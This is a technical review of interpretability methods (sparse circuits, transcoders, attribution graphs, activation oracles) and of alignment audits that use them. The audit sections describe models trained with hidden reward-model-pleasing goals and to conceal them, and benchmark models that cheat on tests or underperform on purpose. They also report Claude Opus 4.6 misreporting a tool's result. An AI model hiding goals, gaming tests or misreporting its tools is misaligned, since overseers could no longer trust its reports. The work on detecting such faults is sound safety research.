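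A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Averaging is also the first step in the bracket transformer that Yao and colleagues designed by hand and in the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted. The extracted program uses the start marker to turn averages back into counts, but the Python circuit seems to have no adequate correction for length.

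Suppose the model closes two brackets only when the average exceeds a threshold of 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model, which failed more often as nested lists got longer. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. A mechanism known from toy tasks had appeared in a language model, and understanding it revealed errors that tests on short inputs would have missed.

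Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number fixed, makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a more capable model. The researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues likewise list unstable training and poor scaling as the method's main limitations.

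Gao's team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate between the models' internal activity at each stage. When they changed the sparse model's quote signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments, on a dense model with four layers, show that the translated signals influence it, but not that both models compute their answers in the same way. The researchers suggest training a bridged model on only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, which might reduce the compute enough to make the approach practical for a frontier model.

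*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes existing models sparser by penalising attention between tokens while trying to maintain performance. The resulting circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to about 100 times fewer connections. As with Somani's rebuilt model, an auditor's findings about the sparser model might not apply to the original.

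Small circuits for chosen tasks don't make a whole model understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across ordinary text without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program describing where the removal changed predictions. They then restored the weight only at the places the program identified. A good description had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, with at most 25% coming from everywhere else, and it also had to work on new text.

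By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights were reliably interpretable in a sparse model from Gao's team and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helped, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed. Even a description that passes identifies only the situations in which a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

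### From toy superposition to feature dictionaries

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, has influenced the study of large models more than any other toy work, though it contributed an idea rather than a circuit. It studied tiny networks that had to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features often occurred together, the network kept two and discarded the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

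The network can discard negative false readings, as in the earlier example of three concepts in a plane. But neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 gives a positive false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. The network can remove these too by subtracting a little from every reading before it discards the negative ones.

If language models store concepts in a similar way, their internal activity at any moment should be a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers can then search for those directions without knowing what they mean. In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this with sparse autoencoders on artificial data, where they could compare the results with the true features. Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model,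 in 2024. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features.

Work on toy models deserves only part of the credit for sparse dictionaries, because the mathematics is decades older. This work showed that training can produce superposition and under what conditions, which gave researchers a reason to use dictionaries on language models. The results there have been mixed, as Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found. Researchers had chosen the features in the toy networks, so they could check whether a dictionary had recovered them. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has missed the feature an auditor needs.

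## Attribution graphs on large models

A feature dictionary lists concepts that may be active inside a model, but it doesn't show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace those steps directly in a large model, without using a toy task or guessing the algorithm in advance. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which they developed at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and also applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

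### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

The method depends on transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. A sparse autoencoder instead re-expresses the model's activity at one point. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also make it easier to trace how features influence each other, because researchers no longer have to follow that influence through MLP neurons that mix several meanings.

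Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running vector at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

feature activity at layer ℓ = threshold(encoder weights × running vector at layer ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of what all features at layer ℓ or earlier write to layer ℓ

The threshold sets weak activity to zero. Training penalises errors in the predicted outputs and also penalises having many features active at once.

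Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers because language models often strengthen the same concept across successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of Copenhagen features seven steps long. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best transcoder on the research model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 would take about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers train the transcoder once per model and can then make graphs for as many prompts as they like.

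### From the substitute to a graph

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. On the 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular output, so the researchers build a more exact version for each prompt:

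1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scales that normalization applied. The substitute uses these recorded values.
2. At every layer and position, they add an error term, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. They calculate how much each feature, input token and error term influences each later feature and the output.
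4. They prune the graph, keeping the parts that matter most to the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change the activity of some groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the two compute the answer the same way.

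Fixing the attention weights and scales makes the third step simple, because the influence of one feature on another is then linear:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how closely the vectors s writes match what t reads, after attention heads have moved those vectors between positions. The total input to t is the sum of all the influences on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with activity 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature with activity 3 and weight 0.4, and an error term that contributes −0.2. Its total input is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 3.

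Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To prune them, the researchers ignore the sign of each influence, scale the influences entering each node to sum to one, and multiply them along each path to the output. If "Austin" supplies half of the input to the output node, and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", then "Texas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through this path. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the links, but reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only about 20%.

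### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both procedures give the same answer, so the output alone doesn't settle the matter. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues made contains three relevant paths:

- Dallas → Texas → say "Austin" → Austin
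- capital → say a capital → say "Austin" → Austin
- Dallas → Austin, without Texas in between

They then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. In a more specific test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

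The California result is more persuasive than the weakening of the Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that changing one feature almost has to change any feature directly linked to it in the graph, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Effects further along, especially on the output, are a better test. The researchers also had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activity, since setting them to zero often had too little effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

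The method can also reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose its rhyme only on reaching the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Researchers would have been unlikely to discover this planning by studying a toy task with a known algorithm.

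### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph's influence they can trace to the input. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at input tokens, as opposed to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens. For one prompt, which the research model completed with "telephone", the scores were:

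| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better transcoder, 39% of the influence in this graph began at error terms. The two scores differ because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If researchers can account for 80% of the input at each step, they can account for only 64% after two steps.

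Interventions test the graphs more directly. Across 20 prompts, the researchers removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with what the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked every effect correctly by size. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement was much worse over several layers, particularly on the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

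Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including the Dallas graph, come from those successes. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Other groups have reproduced the method on smaller models. In a joint report with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B that contains both the two-step route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and the direct one. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that track where clauses end. The model uses these features to read ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and changing the features alters how the model continues the sentence.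 Users of the public site Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the report.

These replications show that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or code. The researchers also had the same problem with error terms, which were often too common for them to trace the important circuits. Scaling up the method is difficult for independent researchers because a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of weights for every later layer that a feature can write to. Saving the internal activity of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens, to shuffle it for training, would alone take more than 130 terabytes.

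### One prompt at a time

The joint report compares attribution graphs to execution traces, which show what a program did on one input but not what it would do on another. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. By contrast, the RASP programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small models make predictions for every input.

Each attribution graph describes only one prompt. To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues tried using the weights between features, which don't change from prompt to prompt. They found many strong weights between features that are never active together and so never affect each other. Adjusting the weights for how often features are active together made more of the connections understandable, but it can hide cases where one feature regularly prevents another from becoming active.

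The approach worked best on a narrow domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers considered only features that were active on at least ten of these sums, and found that most of the connections between these features made sense. This is close to checking a circuit over a declared domain, though without a proof.

Comparing graphs from different prompts is harder in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none because the transcoder had split "say during" into several narrower features. Smaller transcoders have more general features, but they capture less of the model's computation. Transcoders with both broad and narrow features might help.

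A trace may be enough to explain a single puzzling output, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the model would behave that way again.

### Why the model attends where it does

A graph uses the original model's attention weights without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier, but it omits the important part, which is how the model found the right earlier word. The researchers could recognise this gap because they already knew that induction heads perform that step.

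Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a remedy four months later. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, each score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over all pairs of (activity of feature at the receiving position × activity of feature at the earlier position × how well the two match)

Error and constant terms make up the rest. The researchers rank the pairs by size to find what drew the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

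In the "Aunt Sally" example, one group of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The two steps are the same as in the toy model's induction circuit, but the heads matched words partly by meaning and not only by looking for the same token, a detail that someone who knew only the toy circuit would have missed.

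The method also explained more of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945. The original graph linked this choice to the letter B but did not show how the model identified B as correct. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and attend more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. Lieberum and colleagues had only partly explained how Chinchilla's heads find the right letter.

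This remedy required Kamath and colleagues to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other positions, although positions compete for attention. An alternative is to replace the attention layers as well, using the multitoken transcoders described in an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. Kamath and colleagues tried this but found that the transcoders' errors accumulate from layer to layer.

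*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few readable parts. The paper analyses its method in a simplified setting before using it on large language models, as defenders of toy tasks would like researchers to do. A 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread article uses feature pairs to study a head that detects rhymes. When the model reaches "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", and a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line helps explain why.

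### Tests on known mechanisms

A substitute trained to copy a model's activity may reach the same results by a different method. Researchers can check for this in small models whose mechanisms are known.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports a direct test, and a longer online version gives the details. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d.

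The first layer computes a − b − 1, b − a − 1, c − d − 1 and d − c − 1, and sets negative results to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, the first result is 1 and the second is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, so it gives 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The network therefore has to compare the values within each pair before it can combine the results.

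The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's activity perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table in which four first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer. A graph based on this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, which is wrong because removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one read the results of the comparisons, as the network does.

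The penalty for active features helps explain the mistake. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs roughly twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore reduce its penalty by computing more in early layers and skipping intermediate steps.

Language models showed signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

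The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The other graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on unrelated lists. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead. The researchers accept that they can't be sure which graph is closer to the truth.

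A lookup table is unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs, so the toy result may exaggerate the problem. One reader argued that a more convincing test would check whether the substitute makes wrong predictions on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. They hadn't tested this, and another reader who tried a version on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write to only a few nearby layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

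This test affects how to read the scores for the "telephone" prompt. Cross-layer transcoders get higher replacement scores partly because their paths are shorter, which leaves fewer places for errors to enter. But some paths may be short because the transcoder has left out real steps. The direct link from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or it could appear only because the transcoder skipped a step. The California experiment is good evidence for the route through Texas, but it doesn't show whether the shortcut is real.

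In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic found a different mistake with an even simpler function. He trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4, and it learned the right method. He then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once, although the original layer treats it like any other.

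Olah's remedy is to compare how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input. Changing the second number affects only the second output in the original layer, but the memorising feature makes several outputs depend on that number. Penalising this difference during training removed the feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a large model with superposition. But language models' training data also contain many repeated passages, so a transcoder could memorise in this way on a much larger scale.

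Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a real language model. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly explained this in 2023, finding MLP neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones. The cross-layer transcoder also produced features that promote larger numbers, without the careful experiments the earlier team had needed. But some of the most influential features promoted numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another wrongly promoted small numbers, and one had an effect only when the starting year ended in 11.

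Goodfire chose these features using a single prompt, and more prompts might have given a clearer picture. The earlier explanation isn't complete ground truth either, so the differences don't prove that the transcoder is wrong. But they resemble a pattern the joint report describes for addition, where transcoders split smooth structures such as the helix into many separate lookup features. Training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. Some of the disagreement about how language models add may therefore come from the tools used to study them.

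There is still little evidence from networks whose mechanisms are known. Neither hand-built example contains attention, and both are far simpler than the InterpBench transformers, which would make a better test of the whole method. Even so, studying a five-neuron network revealed a possible error in a tool that researchers use on commercial models, and suggested how to look for it.

### Labels and missing parts

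Ameisen and colleagues usually decide what a feature in a graph means by reading passages on which it is active, and they found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones. Even on addition, the easiest case, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one meaning "the answer ends in 5" because of the text that followed it. Plotting the feature's activity over every sum of two numbers below 100 describes it completely within that domain. No such check exists for features related to refusal or deception, where they expect labels to be less accurate.

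Grouping features also requires judgement. For a prompt about an acronym, Lindsey and colleagues combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. To limit the risk of fitting a story to the results, they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This makes the final test fairer, but it doesn't reveal important features left out of the diagram.

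Some of the model's computation is missing from the graph even before anyone labels the nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capital letters, to write malware, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. Transcoders are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text. Larger or better-trained transcoders would reduce the problem, but unusual inputs would probably remain the hardest to capture.

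Inactive features can matter too, but attribution graphs normally include only active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an auditor has to notice that these features are inactive. Auditors can see this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, if they already know to make that comparison.

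### The guarantee a graph offers

An attribution graph and a proved circuit support very different claims. Somani's three-connection quote circuit is a useful comparison because it comes from a model the size of GPT-2 Small, though the task is a toy one.

| | Attribution graph | Somani's proved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The original, studied through a substitute | A rebuilt version of the original |
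| Inputs | One prompt | All 1,280 prompts in the domain |
| Agreement on the output | Exact, because of the error terms | Proved for every prompt |
| Support for the mechanism | Experiments on groups of features | Proof that the circuit needs each connection |
| What it can miss | Unexplained attention, inactive features, and anything inside error terms | Other routes through the full model |

The proof is much stronger within its domain, but it covers only a choice between two quotation marks in a model that nobody uses. The graph can address a question that an auditor might ask about a deployed model, though it offers no guarantee about the mechanism. More interventions make a graph more credible but don't prove it correct, because each experiment tests only the changes that the researchers chose to make.

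Graphs are therefore better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If replacing Texas with California inside the model changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento, an auditor has good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. If a graph contains no feature for deception, the transcoder may have missed it, an attention head may have carried the information, or someone may have mislabeled the feature. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss the computations that matter for safety, although it might sometimes catch a problem by luck.

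## Audits of large models that examined their internals

Researchers can test auditing tools on large models with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. The game provides part of the ground truth that is available in toy tasks. The first team knows which behaviour it planted, so it can tell whether an auditor has identified it, but it doesn't know the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

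### A model with a hidden goal

Several later studies have reused a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal. The goal was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues gave the model documents about a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, for instance by ending a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams discovered the goal.

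Researchers at Anthropic also made attribution graphs of this model. One feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the chat format. The model seemed to have associated the biases with its role as an assistant. When the researchers suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would start the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%.

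The graphs also showed that the model produced one behaviour in a second way. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate", mostly through paths that bypassed the bias features. Training had apparently given it a separate tendency to recommend chocolate, which an auditor who had found only the general goal would have missed.

However, the researchers knew the goal before they looked, so their results don't show that someone who didn't know it could have found it from the graphs. Researchers at Anthropic also found a relevant feature in an open replication of the model, but they didn't run an auditing game and weren't sure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

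Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the model's hidden goal 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

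Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The result may overstate how well the agents perform, since Bricken and colleagues also used this game to develop them. Searching the data was probably so useful because the training documents described the biases. An auditor of a commercial model may lack access to its training data, and the data may not describe the fault.

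### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

A tool that works on one planted goal may fail on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. One model in each pair received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training that penalised confessions directly. Models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the stronger training and about 2% after it.

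The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
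| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, without looking at its internals. For instance, they give it plain text to continue or ask it to write the user's next message. A second language model generates many varied prompts for this. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

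The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's internal activity). On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. The models with the stronger training concealed their behaviour best, so this result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that internal tools will help most when a model conceals something.

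Some tools did better on particular behaviours than their averages suggest. In one version of the model that was sceptical about laws regulating AI, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools in the table.

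Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the auditor find this. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated such people and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version.

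A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

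AuditBench therefore measures how well a small AI auditor uses each tool, and a better auditor might get more out of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues think the difference between tools may shrink as agents improve. The benchmark provides no evidence about circuits, since its 13 sets of tools included neither attribution graphs nor extracted circuits. It also doesn't show that talking to a model is always enough. In an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

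### Describing internal activity in words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about internal activity. An auditor uses one as follows:

1. Run the model under investigation on a prompt and record its running vector at one or more positions, usually from a middle layer.
2. Give the oracle, a specially trained copy of the original model, a prompt that contains a placeholder for each recorded vector and a question, such as "What is the model's goal?"
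3. Near the start of the oracle's computation, add each recorded vector at its placeholder, rescaled to match the vector already there.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The rescaling in the third step is

new vector = old vector + length of old vector × (recorded vector ÷ length of recorded vector)

If the old vector has length 10 and the recorded vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, the recorded vector is doubled to (6, 8) before it is added. This scaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes.

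Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, others about properties of a text, such as whether a review was positive, and the rest about which words came before or after a passage. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on an Nvidia H100, a small fraction of the time it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder.

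The oracles did well in small auditing games. In one, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never used it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. In another, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. In two of the three games about secrets, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the models' outputs.

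Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong. Nobody trained them to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it. They also don't reveal how the model computes anything, and they are themselves neural networks that nobody can read.

An oracle of this kind can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two language models together. The first turns an internal vector into a short text, and the second tries to recover the vector from the text alone. They measure success by

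share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the original vectors)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average vector scores 0. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards text that helps the second model, whether or not the text is true. The descriptions contain some false details. For example, for a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

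Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned rabbits. They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the rhyme changed as they intended. In the game that Marks and colleagues designed, AI agents that used the method did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data.

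### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic used an early version of these descriptions, which it then called activation oracles, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, describes a fault that nobody had planted. Automated tests had shown that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that it had returned the expected one. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

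The model gave the user the right number but a false account of where it came from. When the researchers first looked inside the model, they found active features related to bugs and deception, so they asked whether it was misreporting the result in order to deceive.

They then made an attribution graph for the point at which the model wrote the number. Two mechanisms were competing:

- The model attended to the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. This favoured 492.
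- The model attended to the user's description of the problem. It had already worked out the answer while reading the description, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there. This favoured 491.

The second mechanism prevailed. On this account, the model gave the number it had calculated earlier, and the false report required no intention to deceive.

Features for deception and mistakes also became active after the model wrote 491. The activation oracle's description of the next token included the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model inserted the number because of its earlier calculation, then recognised the discrepancy and represented its own report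 as misleading. Anthropic has no evidence that this behaviour leads to other kinds of deception, but calls the possibility a theoretical concern.

The features gave grounds for suspicion, the graph suggested a possible cause, and the oracle and the invented user messages provided evidence about what happened after the answer. An auditor might have reported deliberate deception from the first features alone, or an innocent slip from the graph alone.

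The checks on this explanation are weaker than those for the graph about Dallas and Austin. The features and the oracle both depend on the model's internal activity, so they aren't fully independent. The invented messages are better evidence, although a sceptical question would be natural after any conversation with two conflicting numbers. Anthropic doesn't mention suppressing the earlier calculation to see whether the model would report 492. Researchers could also test the explanation without looking inside the model, by giving it a problem too hard for it to solve before it called the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should usually report the tool's number.

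### Replies in the wrong language

Another investigation traced a problem in early versions of Opus 4.6 to the training data. These versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English late at night that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka", the most obvious trigger, to "champagne". An activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder feature both indicated that the model was already representing Russian or Russia at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared. Across five conversations that ended in five different languages, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it.

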